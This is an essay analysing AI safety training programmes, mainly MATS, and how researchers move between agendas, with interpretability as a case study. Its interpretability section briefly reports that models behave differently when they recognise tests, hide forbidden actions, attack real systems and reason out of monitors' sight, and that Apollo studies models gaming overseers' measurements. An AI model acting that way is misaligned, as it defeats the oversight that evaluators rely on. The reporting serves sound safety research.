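Students cause swings in engineers' wages by choosing the career based on what engineers earn at the time they enrol, rather than what engineers will earn when those students graduate. 80,000 Hours' *Why are wages less stable in skilled professions?* describes this cycle and recommends looking at average earnings over many years. That is sensible advice for a would-be engineer but harder to apply to research agendas that are only a few years old.

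Ryoo and Rosen (2004), in *The Engineering Labor Market*, disputed Freeman's view of students. They agreed that enrolment responds strongly to career prospects, but found that a model in which students partly forecast future demand fitted the US data reasonably well. In such a model, a student who sees crowded engineering courses expects more competition after graduation and may choose another subject, so gluts and shortages are smaller.

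The National Academies' *Neglected Margins of Adjustment* describes how the researchers tested, in an earlier version of their work, whether students look ahead. They compared versions of the model in which students relied on current wages, past wages, estimated future wages, or a combination of past and future wages, and concluded that students did look ahead. Other participants in the discussion doubted that the result would apply as well to people with doctorates, who train for longer. They also pointed out that a turning point in demand is much harder to predict than a trend, and may not appear in the data until years later. A field pivot is a turning point of this kind.

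Later evidence from biomedical science gives more support to Freeman. The budget of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) roughly doubled, from $13.7 billion in 1998 to $28.1 billion in 2004. Blume-Kohout and Clack (2013), in *Are Graduate Students Rational?*, found that a 1% rise in biomedical scientists' current relative wages was associated with about 3.4% more new doctoral students. Each additional place funded by the NIH was associated with about one more new student in the same year. Many of these students finished their doctorates just as the funding stopped growing, and after 2006 the number of people completing doctorates each year generally exceeded the growth in related jobs. The wage data cover only 12 years, too few to settle the dispute about foresight, but the findings suggest that funded places can bring people into a field whether or not there will be jobs for them later.

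AI safety resembles this case more than it resembles engineering. MATS has far more applicants than it can accept. If half the people interested in an interpretability stream expected a glut and applied elsewhere, its mentors could probably still fill their places. Applicants also get little warning from pay, because MATS advertises the same stipend for every agenda, however crowded. Ryoo and Rosen's answer to Freeman therefore helps only if the people who choose mentors and fund places look ahead.

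They argued that governments should not subsidise technical training ahead of demand unless governments know more about the future than students and employers do. A free fellowship is a subsidy of this kind, so the same argument applies to its funders. The funders could reply that wages do not reflect the value of preventing a catastrophe, so the market would train too few researchers. This is a good reason to train more people, but it does not show that funders can predict which agendas will need them.

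A single programme also can't easily prevent a glut of researchers. *Introduction to "U.S. Engineering in a Global Economy"* (Freeman and Salzman, 2018) describes what happened when demand for petroleum engineers rose in the early 2000s. Two leading departments, at Texas A&M and the University of Texas at Austin, tried to limit the increase in students, but other departments admitted so many that by 2015 there were five times as many graduates as a decade earlier, more than the industry was hiring. Oil prices then fell and reduced demand further. If MATS cut its places in a crowded agenda, other fellowships could likewise expand theirs.

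Training is faster in AI safety, and a delay of 18 months should produce shorter cycles than a four-year degree or a doctorate of more than five years. But opinion in AI safety also changes faster, so newcomers may still arrive after the reasons for training them have weakened.

According to the talent study, technical organisations in late 2025 mostly wanted people who could quickly run experiments on established agendas. Most interviewees expected people who create new lines of research to become more valuable within two years, as AI took over more routine experiments. A summer 2026 fellow with a one-year extension would finish near the end of that period. A programme that selected only for current demand might therefore train too many experimenters. If the forecast is wrong, though, a programme that trained people to set agendas might leave them without jobs.

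One reader asked MATS how well the predictions in the 2024 version of the study had held up. John Teichman, who wrote the new version, replied that MATS had not formally checked, though he thought the main categories were still sound, and suggested looking again in two years. MATS could run a more useful test by asking its advisors to rate each agenda twice, once as it stands and once as they expect it to stand in 18 months, and then comparing both ratings with the advisors' views 18 months later. If the forecasts were no more accurate than the current ratings, MATS would gain more from letting fellows choose their topics later than from trying to forecast further ahead.

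## Whether researchers change agenda after training

A delay in the intake matters less if researchers can easily change agenda after training. In the intake model, established researchers are assumed to close about a tenth of the gap between actual and favoured shares each year, but nobody has measured that rate in AI safety. Lock-in also depends on how easily researchers can switch, because it requires people to stay in the agenda they trained in.

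### What a fellow can take to another agenda

Suppose a fellow spends the summer looking for signs of deception inside a language model and then wants to work on AI control. They can still run experiments, recognise a misleading result and write a paper, but they would have to learn to design and attack a monitoring system, and find control researchers who trust their work.

Many of the skills fellows find difficult are useful in any empirical agenda. In MATS's review of the extension from April to July 2024, fellows said they had struggled more with research methods and the details of machine learning than with basic programming. They wanted help with storing results, managing software and training language models by reinforcement learning. Interpretability fellows relied on TransformerLens, a software library for examining a model's internals, while evaluations fellows increasingly used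 Inspect, a testing framework from the UK's AI Security Institute. Both tools had good tutorials, so a fellow who switches between these agendas should be able to learn the other tool in weeks.

Contacts are harder to transfer to a new agenda. A mentor's reference counts most with people who already trust that mentor's judgement, and many of them work on similar problems. Collaborators from an interpretability stream may be little help to someone moving into policy. Even a good publication record loses some of its value when a researcher changes agenda. Under the formula MATS used to score empirical applicants for summer 2026, applicants with adjacent rather than direct experience lost 15% of the research skills component.

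In its 2026 study of talent needs, MATS recommended standardised evaluations by mentors. These could let employers working on other agendas compare fellows without knowing their mentors. But they would have to be more informative than MATS's existing ratings, which mostly reflect one overall impression.

The extension probably ties fellows more closely to their first agenda. In 2024 they needed their mentor's endorsement and a good research plan to get in, and almost all applied because they wanted to continue what they had started. After only ten weeks of work, few had results ready to publish, so changing agenda would have meant giving up the project just before it produced them. But at least 60% of the 16 who answered a survey at the end were unsure about their career direction, including which agendas were most promising.

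### The pivot penalty

Hill, Yin, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *The pivot penalty in research*, measured what happens when researchers in any field move away from their earlier work. They used millions of scientific papers and US patents. For each paper, they counted how often it cited each journal, did the same for the author's recent papers, and compared the two lists:

pivot = 1 − cos(old, new)

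The cosine is 1 if the two lists contain the same journals in the same proportions and 0 if they have no journals in common. A researcher who used to cite two journals equally and now cites only one of them has made a pivot of 1 − 1/√2, or about 0.29. One who now cites only new journals has made a pivot of 1.

A paper counted as high-impact if it was among the 5% most cited in its field and year. Papers with the smallest pivots reached that level 7.4% of the time, compared with 2.2% for those with the largest. The penalty for pivoting appeared in nearly every field and had grown over five decades.

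Researchers might pivot because their old work was going badly, which would make pivots look more harmful than they are. Hill and colleagues therefore also studied pivots prompted by outside events, including those of researchers who had built on papers that were later retracted and researchers who took up COVID-19 in 2020. Larger pivots were followed by lower impact in these cases too.

In The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), an anonymous reviewer of an earlier version of the paper praised the data but thought the paper had neglected the benefits of pivoting. The reviewer suggested that the timing of rewards and changes in journals' preferences might explain some of the penalty, and questioned the use of journals, rather than fields, to measure how far people had moved.

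That last objection is especially important for AI safety, because papers on interpretability and control often cite the same few machine-learning conferences and online forums. By this measure, a researcher who moved between the two agendas might hardly have pivoted at all. A biologist's first paper on AI safety would be more likely to have a pivot close to 1. Newcomers from distant fields may therefore face most of the penalty when they enter, whichever agenda they join, and much less if they later move within the field.

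Changing agenda can be worthwhile even if it greatly reduces a researcher's chance of success. The chance of a high-impact paper was about 3.4 times as high for the smallest pivots as for the largest (7.4/2.2). If a researcher's chance of doing something important in AI safety fell by the same factor, the move would still be worthwhile if success in the new agenda were more than 3.4 times as valuable as success in the old one. A move between neighbouring agendas would require a far smaller advantage. But citations are a poor measure of value, because a paper on a popular agenda can attract them without reducing any risk.

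Short projects also limit the time lost if a change of agenda goes badly. A fellow can try a new agenda for 12 weeks and then go back, whereas a biologist might need several years to set up a laboratory. The penalty for switching may be temporary, because someone who stays in the new area builds up a record there, and their next paper no longer counts as a large pivot.

Researchers who keep the same agenda can also lose impact when the rest of their field moves. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) reports this pattern among machine-learning researchers during the rise of deep learning, when the leading conferences turned to the new methods. Machine learning is a closer parallel to AI safety than most of the sciences Hill and colleagues covered. The paper also cites earlier evidence that frequent changes of topic reduce researchers' productivity early in their careers but increase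 it later. A new fellow may therefore do better to finish one project before moving, even if a more experienced researcher should move immediately.

### What it costs to draw scientists to a new topic

While Hill and colleagues measured how well researchers do after changing topic, Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, asked how much money it takes to get them to change. The NIH, the world's largest funder of biomedical research, usually lets scientists propose their own topics, but sometimes runs competitions that set aside $2–3 million for work on a narrow subject, such as brain tumours in children. Myers measured how closely each competition's subject matched each scientist's earlier publications, and then looked at who applied.

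Myers used those choices to put a price on familiarity with a subject. If scientists are as likely to apply for a large sum on an unfamiliar subject as for a small sum on a familiar one, the difference between the two sums is roughly what familiarity is worth to them. Myers also had to account for the number of competitors, since a large sum is less attractive if many others are likely to apply.

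Myers found that researchers would need a fourfold increase in funding to take on a project one standard deviation less similar to their previous work, which is a surprisingly small scientific distance. Myers gives the example of a team that has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. A dengue vaccine trial in the same species would be more similar to that work than a typical next project, and a trial of a vaccine against the monkey equivalent of HIV would be about average. The team would need about four times as much money to choose the HIV-equivalent trial over the dengue trial.

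*Scientist Led or Mission Oriented* (Myers, 2019) estimates that a scientist would have to expect to receive about $4 million to change their work by 30%, more than any of the NIH's common grants provides. Scientists' interest in applying also falls very quickly as the topic gets further from their current work. *Nudging science in new directions* (American Economic Association, 2020) reports that being in the top percentile of similarity had roughly 100 times the effect on applications of being at the 80th percentile.

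The $4 million is a poor guide to the cost of getting an AI safety researcher to change agenda. Biomedical scientists may have to replace equipment when they change subject, and a single item often costs over $100,000. AI safety researchers can mostly use the same computers for any agenda. MATS, for example, advertises the same $24,000 of computing to all its winter 2027 fellows. The NIH also uses these competitions partly to fill gaps, so they often cover subjects that scientists were avoiding. When a field pivots, many researchers already think the new work is more valuable, so they should need less persuading.

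Other barriers may carry over better to AI safety. Myers also attributes scientists' reluctance to change direction to specialised knowledge, personal preferences and social pressure, all of which exist in AI safety. But the comparison fits a mentor with ten years in one agenda better than a fellow at the end of a summer, who has at most a few months of specialised knowledge to lose.

Myers also compared applicants whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of funding differed because of unrelated NIH budget constraints. Winners published more than losers, and their papers were closer to the subject the NIH wanted. Both effects faded after four to five years.

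If a multi-million-dollar grant redirects a scientist for only a few years, a summer fellowship may not permanently redirect someone who already has a line of research. This is weaker evidence against lock-in for people whose first serious research is the fellowship. In MATS's 2024 alumni survey, only 20% of respondents had a PhD and 40% had no degree above a bachelor's. Many of them may have started their first line of research at MATS and may later find it hard to leave.

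### What MATS alumni report

In the first half of 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, which ran from winter 2021-22 to summer 2023. Of the 72 who replied, 49% were working or interning on AI alignment or control, and another 29% were doing alignment research independently, for a total of 78% in the field. Because only 46% of alumni replied, the share of all alumni still in the field could be anywhere from 36%, if everyone who did not reply had left, to 90%, if they had all stayed.

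MATS also looks up where its alumni work, which should give a better estimate because it doesn't rely on people replying. In 2025 MATS reported that 80% of those who had graduated before that year were working on AI safety or security. The current figure is 75%, but it covers everyone who took part before 2026. The drop may only mean that recent graduates are still looking for work.

A smaller follow-up suggests how unsettled that period is. About five months after the 2024 extension, MATS heard from 18 of its 36 fellows. Eleven were working full-time on AI safety and three had no job. A third of respondents were doing independent research, which in principle makes it easy to change agenda, although they would still have to persuade a funder to support the new project.

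Between July and September 2025, MATS surveyed alumni again and got 123 responses. It asked how the programme had helped them:

| What alumni credited | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Better research or technical skills | 32 |
| A stronger résumé | 30 |
| Professional connections | 24 |
| A reference from their mentor | 21 |
| Individual support from MATS staff | 13 |

Skills received more mentions than any other single benefit in the MATS alumni survey. MATS concluded that alumni mostly credited connections and validation, but that holds only if the résumé, connections and references are added together. It is just as reasonable to group the résumé with skills, because a fellow can take skills and most of a résumé to a new agenda. Those two have 62 mentions, against 45 for connections and references. Respondents could probably give several answers, so the same people may be counted in both groups.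 They also chose to take part, and MATS warns that successful and engaged alumni are overrepresented. The survey suggests that MATS gives its fellows much that would help them change agenda, and some things that would encourage them to stay.

These figures don't measure whether anyone changed agenda. Someone who trained in interpretability, then worked on control and later joined a governance institute would count as a success for the field at every stage. The 2024 report mentions only that interest in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the algorithms inside a model, was common among alumni who planned to continue in research. It gives no number and doesn't compare this interest with what they had worked on at MATS.

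The plans it quotes differ. One person was considering AI governance because it seemed to lack people with technical knowledge. Another planned to finish their current project and then decide whether to leave research for grantmaking or for a programme like MATS. A third wanted to continue with interpretability and use it to monitor models for deception. These answers show that some alumni were open to a change, but they don't show how many made one.

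MATS could use records it already has to test whether training keeps researchers in an agenda. For summer 2026, 40 fellows joined their first-choice stream and 18 joined a stream they had not listed. If training keeps people in an agenda, the 18 should still be working on their stream's agenda two years later almost as often as the 40. If people stay mainly because they already liked the subject, a much larger share of the 18 than of the 40 should have left. Eighteen people are too few to answer the question, but several cohorts together might be enough.

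That comparison would separate the effect of training from that of taste, but it would not show how MATS fellows differ from people who learned elsewhere. To study that difference, MATS could follow the roughly 60 applicants whom streams ranked that summer but who received no offer. Many will have entered the field by another route. If they were more likely than the fellows to later leave the agenda they had applied to work on, that would be evidence of lock-in.

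### Alumni who become mentors

Training can also preserve an agenda into the next generation of researchers. A fellow learns an agenda, finds a job or founds an organisation, gains enough experience to supervise others, and then applies to MATS as a mentor. If they still work on the same agenda, MATS may choose more fellows for it than it otherwise would, whereas a mentor who has changed direction brings newer work into the programme.

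The profiles in MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security* let readers compare some alumni's training with what they did next.

| Alumnus | Mentor at MATS | Work during or soon after MATS | Later work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marius Hobbhahn | Evan Hubinger | Posts on interpretability | Co-founded Apollo Research, which studies scheming |
| Jesse Hoogland | Evan Hubinger | Deceptive AI | Runs Timaeus, which studies how models develop during training |
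| Nina Panickssery | Evan Hubinger | Steering a language model through its internal activity | Alignment research at Anthropic |
| Johannes Treutlein | Evan Hubinger | Risks of models that make predictions | Alignment stress-testing at Anthropic |
| Joseph Bloom | Neel Nanda | Interpretability tools | Leads model transparency at the UK's AI Security Institute |
| Thomas Larsen | John Wentworth, then Nate Soares | An overview of approaches to AI safety | Founded a policy advocacy group, then joined the AI Futures Project |

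Four people whom Hubinger mentored went on to different work. Hoogland became interested in how models develop while he was at MATS, then helped to organise two conferences that led to a new agenda, developmental interpretability. Larsen left technical research for policy, while Panickssery and Treutlein both went to Anthropic, where Hubinger works. The six MATS profiles show that some people can leave the agenda they trained in and still be successful, but they cannot show how often alumni do so. MATS picked the profiles to attract applicants, so founders are probably overrepresented.

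Hobbhahn was a MATS fellow in winter 2022-23 and has since returned as a mentor. MATS's *AI Evaluations* describes his stream as covering scheming (a model covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend), control and the science of evaluations. In MATS's *Apollo Research Science of Scheming*, Apollo offers fellows projects such as testing whether a model tries to satisfy its overseers' measurements instead of its developers' intentions. Scheming is still Hobbhahn's main subject, and in October 2026 he published work on how to evaluate models for it.

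Whether Hobbhahn continued Hubinger's agenda depends on what counts as an agenda. Hubinger's stream was about deceptive AI, and scheming, which Hobbhahn's company studies, is much the same problem. But Hobbhahn wrote about interpretability during his fellowship, while his company now relies heavily on evaluations and other experiments on models' behaviour. So he still works on the same problem, but mainly with a different method. If MATS surveyed alumni only about their current agenda, it would miss this change, so it should record the problem and the method separately.

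Bloom first passed on something close to what he had learned. After training under Nanda, he wrote SAE Lens, a software package for sparse autoencoders, according to MATS's *Joseph Bloom*. Sparse autoencoders split a model's internal activity into parts that people may be able to interpret. He then mentored at LASR, another research programme, where he and his fellows worked within Nanda's agenda but tested one of its main tools, writing a paper about a weakness in sparse autoencoders.

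Bloom has since changed focus. He describes his team's current concerns as oversight, including auditing models, keeping them possible to monitor, and preventing or detecting scheming. Several other interpretability researchers have also moved in recent years, and Nanda, his former mentor, now takes a broader approach. Bloom may have reached his new focus independently or through the same change of opinion as Nanda. Either way, the people he taught at LASR learned a method that is no longer central to his own work, and although they can follow him, nothing in their earlier training makes them do so.

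Alumni can keep an agenda going by themselves only if each fellow trained in it leads, on average, to at least one more. Let *p* be the fraction of fellows trained in an agenda who later become mentors, *k* the number of fellows each mentor trains, and *r* the fraction of those mentors who still teach the agenda they learned. Each fellow then leads to an average of *pkr* later fellows in the same agenda. If 5% become mentors, each trains ten people and 60% still teach what they learned, *pkr* is 0.3, and the agenda would shrink with each generation unless mentors also came from elsewhere.

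These numbers are invented, and mentors vary widely around the average. MATS says that Nanda has worked with about 60 fellows. If one of them became an equally prolific mentor in the same agenda, that person would replace him. An agenda's persistence may therefore depend more on what a few very active mentors do than on the typical graduate.

MATS advisors can reject alumni as mentors if they no longer find the alumni's agendas promising. But alumni can also become advisors, as Hobbhahn did for winter 2024-25, only two years after his own fellowship.

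## Interpretability from 2023 to 2026 as a test of lock-in

Interpretability was the largest agenda at MATS in winter 2023-24. Over the next three years, several of its leading researchers publicly lowered their expectations for its most ambitious form. That makes it a good test for lock-in, because there is evidence besides headcount that some reasons for its popularity had weakened.

If training had locked people in, interpretability's share of new fellows should have stayed high after researchers changed their minds, and the people trained in it should have kept using the older methods. If the system had been responsive, the share should have fallen within a cohort or two, and former fellows should have changed methods about as readily as other researchers.

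### The agenda's share at MATS

Fellows in the winter 2023-24 MATS programme presented their work at a two-day symposium at the end of the programme. Interpretability took up the whole first day and featured in 52% of all presentations, while mechanistic interpretability alone featured in 37%. The *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* called mechanistic interpretability "relatively over-represented". For the next cohort, MATS planned to reduce its share and increase the share of evaluations, scalable oversight and control.

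By the following winter, interpretability's share was much lower.

| Cohort | What the figure counts | Interpretability's share |
|---|---|---|
| Winter 2023-24 | Presentations | 52% |
| Winter 2023-24 | Fellows | 44% |
| Winter 2024-25 | Researchers who applied to mentor | 28% |
| Winter 2024-25 | Accepted mentors | 18% |
| Winter 2024-25 | Fellows | 23% |

The number of interpretability fellows at MATS fell from about 28 to 18, although the whole cohort grew from 63 to 77. MATS may have classified fellows slightly differently in the two years, but that is unlikely to explain such a large drop. The fall would have been larger if every mentor had taken the same number of fellows, because interpretability mentors took an average of 2.6 each and other mentors took 1.9.

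MATS made its plan in spring 2024, before most of the bad news about interpretability became public, to correct an imbalance in its own portfolio rather than to follow a change of opinion. The share therefore did not keep rising for 18 months, as it does in the intake model when programmes follow opinion late. But opinion may have started to turn by the time MATS's advisors rated mentors for winter 2024-25. *Neel Nanda*, the MATS page for his stream, dates his growing pessimism about ambitious mechanistic interpretability to mid-2024.

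The share is harder to follow after that because MATS now puts interpretability in a broad empirical track with control, evaluations, scalable oversight and other experimental work. *Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles* provides the best clue for summer 2026. The interpretability, evaluations and control groups each ranked 41 to 60 applicants, so interpretability accounted for between 25% and 42% of their combined total. Its share of the whole cohort was probably lower, because the cohort also included theory, governance and security. These figures count people whom mentors wanted, not people who joined, but they suggest that interpretability was still a major agenda, though no longer the dominant one.

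### Why researchers lowered their expectations

Much of the disappointment concerned sparse autoencoders. At any point in its processing, a language model's internal activity is a list of thousands of numbers, *x*. A sparse autoencoder learns a large set of directions, *d*₁, *d*₂ and so on, and approximates *x* by adding a few of them together:

*x* ≈ *b* + *a*₁*d*₁ + *a*₂*d*₂ + …

Here *b* is a constant, and almost all the *a*'s are zero for any given piece of text. Researchers hoped that each direction would correspond to one concept, so that a person could see what the model was representing by checking which *a*'s were not zero.

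In early 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, interpretability researchers at Google DeepMind, tested whether this helped with the practical task of detecting harmful intent in users' requests. They trained classifiers on about 4,000 examples, some with jailbreaks (wording designed to get around a model's safeguards). They then tested them on 3,850 unfamiliar examples, including new jailbreaks and harmless requests that looked harmful. The team expected sparse autoencoders to do well on these, because a classifier that relied on a few meaningful concepts should be less easily misled by superficial patterns.

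The simplest method, a linear probe, did best. It multiplies each number in *x* by a learned weight and adds up the results, and it was nearly perfect even on the unfamiliar examples. A classifier using a single direction from the autoencoder could not even fit the training data. One using about 20 directions fit the training data but did distinctly worse than the probe on the unfamiliar examples. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap. A linear probe also did worse when given the autoencoder's approximation instead of *x*, which suggests that the approximation loses useful information.

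Smith and colleagues stopped prioritising basic research on sparse autoencoders and speculated that the field had over-invested in them. This experiment alone would not have changed their direction, but other groups were getting similar results. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simple methods could match sparse autoencoders on several tasks where the autoencoders had at first looked promising. *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* describes how apparent successes kept disappearing when the researchers tried harder to find a good alternative. They found this discouraging because "we really wanted SAEs to win".

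*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* later helped to explain why progress had been so hard to judge. It used artificial data in which the true features were known. Three of four leading designs found only 7–9% of those features, although their approximations accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. Researchers had been improving the approximations without knowing whether this brought them closer to finding the concepts a model uses.

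Nanda told Wiblin on the 80,000 Hours podcast that the most ambitious vision of mechanistic interpretability was probably dead. This warning could reach newcomers who had not yet chosen a research agenda.

In December 2025 Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explained that Nanda's team had given up on fully reverse-engineering models. The team was disappointed with its own and others' progress, and existing techniques worked poorly on large models that reason at length and act as agents. The team now starts with a problem that matters for making AGI go well, chooses a task on current models that measures progress, and tries the simplest methods first.

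Its main example came from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misaligned behaviour on a set of existing tests, partly because it recognised them as tests. Jack Lindsey's team altered the model's internal activity to make it less likely to recognise a test, and the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. The best method used the difference between a single pair of prompts. Sparse autoencoders did no better, despite years of work on them.

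Anthropic's interpretability team made a similar change. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote on 3 December that the team had long aimed to understand models' mechanisms fully but now concentrated on work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason was that full understanding had proved difficult. The other reasons mostly concerned a greater need for interpretability. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people who monitor written reasoning may miss more. Investigators also need to find out why models have attacked real computer systems or tried to hide forbidden actions.

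The case for complete reverse-engineering had weakened, but there was in some ways more reason to be able to inspect a model's internals, so the case for interpretability as a whole had not collapsed. A test for lock-in should look at the ambitious branch and its tools. If MATS had stopped training interpretability researchers after the results of 2025, fewer people would have been ready to build the internal monitors that Anthropic wanted in 2026.

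Some researchers think the field has made the wrong change. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that if interpretability always has to beat simpler methods on practical tasks, the work that survives will be whatever scores well, whether or not it helps anyone understand the model. Its example is the method in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026), which trains one model to describe another's internal activity in words and a second to reconstruct the activity from the description. The critic objects that nobody can trace which part of the activity led to a description, and that the describing model may make things up.

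That is a serious risk for a monitor. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did check their main findings with other methods, including cases where Claude Opus 4.6 believed it was being tested but did not say so. Those checks support the individual findings but would be hard to repeat for every description a monitor produces. If the critic is right, a system that quickly moves newcomers to pragmatic work would be making a mistake, even though it is responsive.

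### Whether fellows changed with their mentors

Nanda's stream has stayed about the same size, but its work has changed.

| | Winter 2023-24 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | Techniques for reverse-engineering models, including sparse autoencoders | Whatever suits the problem, including reading and editing a model's written reasoning |
| People in the online training phase | 30 | About 32 |
| Fellows in the main programme | 10 | About 8 |
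| Share of the MATS cohort | 16% | 7% |

In 2023 Nanda asked applicants to spend about ten hours on a small open problem in mechanistic interpretability. Those he accepted for training watched him do research, studied well-known papers on reverse-engineering, and then worked in pairs on a two-week project. One of the papers was *Towards Monosemanticity*, which had helped popularise sparse autoencoders only weeks before. But the training also included a discussion called "Is Mech Interp Useful?", so trainees heard doubts about the agenda as they learned it.

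New trainees could start learning the new approach about two months after Nanda's team explained it publicly. Ha's notice lists 23 December 2025 as the application deadline for the summer 2026 stream, three weeks after the team published its pragmatic vision, and 2 February as the start of online training. Many trainees also had few old habits in the field to change. Five of Nanda's eight fellows in summer 2025 had arrived with minimal experience of mechanistic interpretability.

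Fellows' projects changed too. MATS's list for winter 2024 includes a paper by Jacob Dunefsky and Philippe Chlenski, who worked with Nanda on transcoders, a tool closely related to sparse autoencoders. They used transcoders to study how a small model compares two numbers. A year later, Smith and colleagues listed transcoders among the methods they no longer expected to transform the field.

Google DeepMind describes several later MATS projects in the newer style. Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang removed concepts from a model's internal activity during training to stop it learning a related, unwanted pattern that every training example contained. Constantin Venhoff and Ivan Arcuschin studied what a model gains from being trained to reason. They had an ordinary model write the answers and used a reasoning model only to signal when it should reconsider, which recovered much of the reasoning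 model's performance. The team chose these projects to illustrate its approach, so they may not be typical, but fellows were working in the new way before the team published its case for it.

Lindsey's fellows have also worked on newer methods. While at MATS, Christina Lu studied how a model represents its "Assistant" character, and she later co-wrote the paper on natural language autoencoders. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe an Anthropic Fellows project that improved the Jacobian lens, the team's recent technique for reading concepts from the middle of a model's processing.

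These cases suggest that mentors who change direction take their current fellows with them. Lock-in depends more on what fellows do after they leave. Two of Nanda's former fellows, Josh Engels and Arthur Conmy, helped to produce the evidence against the older methods. Engels co-wrote *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Conmy worked on Google DeepMind's experiment, and both signed the pragmatic vision. Conmy now teaches the newer form of interpretability in his own MATS stream. According to MATS's *Arthur Conmy*, his fellows compare interpretability techniques with simpler ones, and he is interested in reasoning models and in finding strange behaviour in ordinary models. He also interviews people from Nanda's training phase whom Nanda cannot take.

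Some fellows found faults much earlier. In winter 2023-24, Niels uit de Bos worked with Adrià Garriga-Alonso to test three published accounts of how small models perform particular tasks. Two of the accounts failed even on ordinary inputs. Nanda's trainees were studying the paper that presented one of those two accounts that same winter.

Lee Sharkey has changed methods while keeping the more ambitious aim. In winter 2023-24, one of Sharkey's fellows helped develop a better way to train sparse autoencoders. On the MATS page *Lee Sharkey*, Sharkey now asks for projects informed by parameter decomposition, which tries to break up a model's learned weights instead of its activity. Google DeepMind also regards complete reverse-engineering as a reasonable bet for some people, so a few fellows' continued work towards it is not in itself a sign of lock-in.

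Other evidence fits lock-in better. In 2024 Kidd wrote that fellows would generally prefer to continue with their current agenda, possibly because MATS had selected them so strictly for it. In summer 2026, interpretability streams still favoured applicants with strong mathematics much more than evaluations or control streams did. Reading a model's written reasoning should require less mathematics than reverse-engineering the model, so some mentors may still have been choosing people suited to the older work. But the preference might also come from streams like Sharkey's, where mathematics remains useful.

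The most informative group would be the 28 or so interpretability fellows from winter 2023-24, who trained just before opinion turned. MATS has not published what they all work on now. Those who kept publishing or became mentors are the easiest to follow, but they may be unusually adaptable. Someone who quietly went on refining sparse autoencoders, or who left the field because those skills were no longer in demand, would be much harder to find.

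Interpretability was also an easy agenda to correct. Researchers could compare a sparse autoencoder with a linear probe and see which did better. Their experience with models' internals remained useful for the new problems. And Nanda, one of the programme's most active mentors, publicly changed his mind. If he had kept recruiting for the original programme, many of the same newcomers might have learned methods that he now doubts. This one case shows that training does not always produce lock-in, but an agenda with slower feedback or a more stubborn leader could turn out differently.

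### From theory to experiments

The move from theoretical to empirical work at MATS is a harder case, because researchers never agreed that the reasons for theory had weakened. In 2024 Kidd described the winter 2023-24 cohort as the one most dominated by empirical research so far. Only 8% of its fellows worked on agent foundations and 3% on formal verification, which uses mathematics to prove that a system has certain properties.

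Kidd had worried about founder effects, but theory declined despite its prominence in the early cohorts. It did not disappear. In winter 2024-25, 13% of fellows were in the agency track, although the track also covered subjects such as cooperation between AI agents. In summer 2026, theory streams wanted to accept more applicants than MATS had places for.

In their dispute over the quality of fellows, Kidd welcomed this change and Habryka was unhappy with the results. But in a reply to readers of the *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, Kidd named five people whose work on agent foundations he would have liked to see continue at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that was known for theoretical research but was turning to technical governance.

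At least three of the five found other work. Peter Barnett moved into technical governance at the same institute. MATS lists papers from winter 2023-24 by two others, Vivek Hebbar and Thomas Kwa. Hebbar worked on training models to resist harmful behaviour, and Kwa helped use interpretability to prove how accurately a small model performs a task. Their experience in theory evidently did not prevent them from moving to experiments, though Kwa's project still relied heavily on mathematics.

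Their moves do not show whether the field was right to shift. More capable models make experiments more informative, which is a good reason to run more of them. But experimental work is also easier to supervise, publish and get hired for, which would draw newcomers away from theory even if theory were as promising as before. An agenda could then lose its researchers before anyone had shown that it was failing, which is the opposite of lock-in. It would also be slow to recover, because a small cohort of theorists leaves few people to mentor the next.

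In summer 2026 MATS still offered a stream on agent foundations and another with the Alignment Research Center, a small non-profit in Berkeley. The center wanted fellows with a strong background in mathematics to help develop a way to explain how neural networks produce their behaviour. This aim was close to the one Nanda's team had given up, but the center was pursuing it through theory.

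## The kinds of jobs that training leads to

Training can steer newcomers towards a kind of work or an employer, as well as a research agenda. Most fellowships teach research, and many of their mentors work at the companies that build the most capable AI models. If the field decided that it needed more campaigners, or that safety researchers should leave those companies, programmes might be slow to adjust, even if they could easily change research agendas.

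### Whether programmes train too many researchers

In 2025 Chris Clay argued that the routes into AI safety were over-optimised for producing researchers. Clay had finished Non-Trivial, a selective fellowship for people who have not yet started university, and expected the next step to be fairly easy, but spent six months applying to other fellowships without success. After about 30 hours of research and conversations with people in the field, Clay concluded that other kinds of work had a greater shortage of people. In a survey of 25 leaders in effective altruism, for example, the skills most in demand were leadership, policy expertise and media engagement.

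Clay knew of more than 20 full-time fellowships, but only three were for people who did not want to be researchers, and each of those accepted at most 2% of applicants. In Kairos and Constellation's estimate for 2026, about 300 of 2,300 fellows (13%) are training for something other than research. Yet 500 of the 1,100 people in McAleese's 2025 count of the field (45%) did non-technical work. Some of those 500 do governance research, so comparing the two percentages exaggerates the gap, but many people probably get non-research jobs without training for them.

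Clay thought that many of those jobs went to people who had first been selected as researchers. Fellowship graduates are committed and have a recognised credential, so they are overrepresented among the people available to run organisations or work on policy, even if they are best at research. Clay suggested that someone at the 94th percentile for research might narrowly miss a fellowship but be at the 99th percentile for government work.

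A rough calculation shows how much talent this could waste. Suppose that ability in research and ability in government work both follow a bell curve, with a correlation of 0.5. Only about 4% of people at the 94th percentile for research would then be in the top 1% for government work, so Clay's example is unusual. But a programme that accepted the top 5% for research would still turn away about two thirds of the top 1% for government work. If the correlation were 0.8, it would turn away about a quarter of them.

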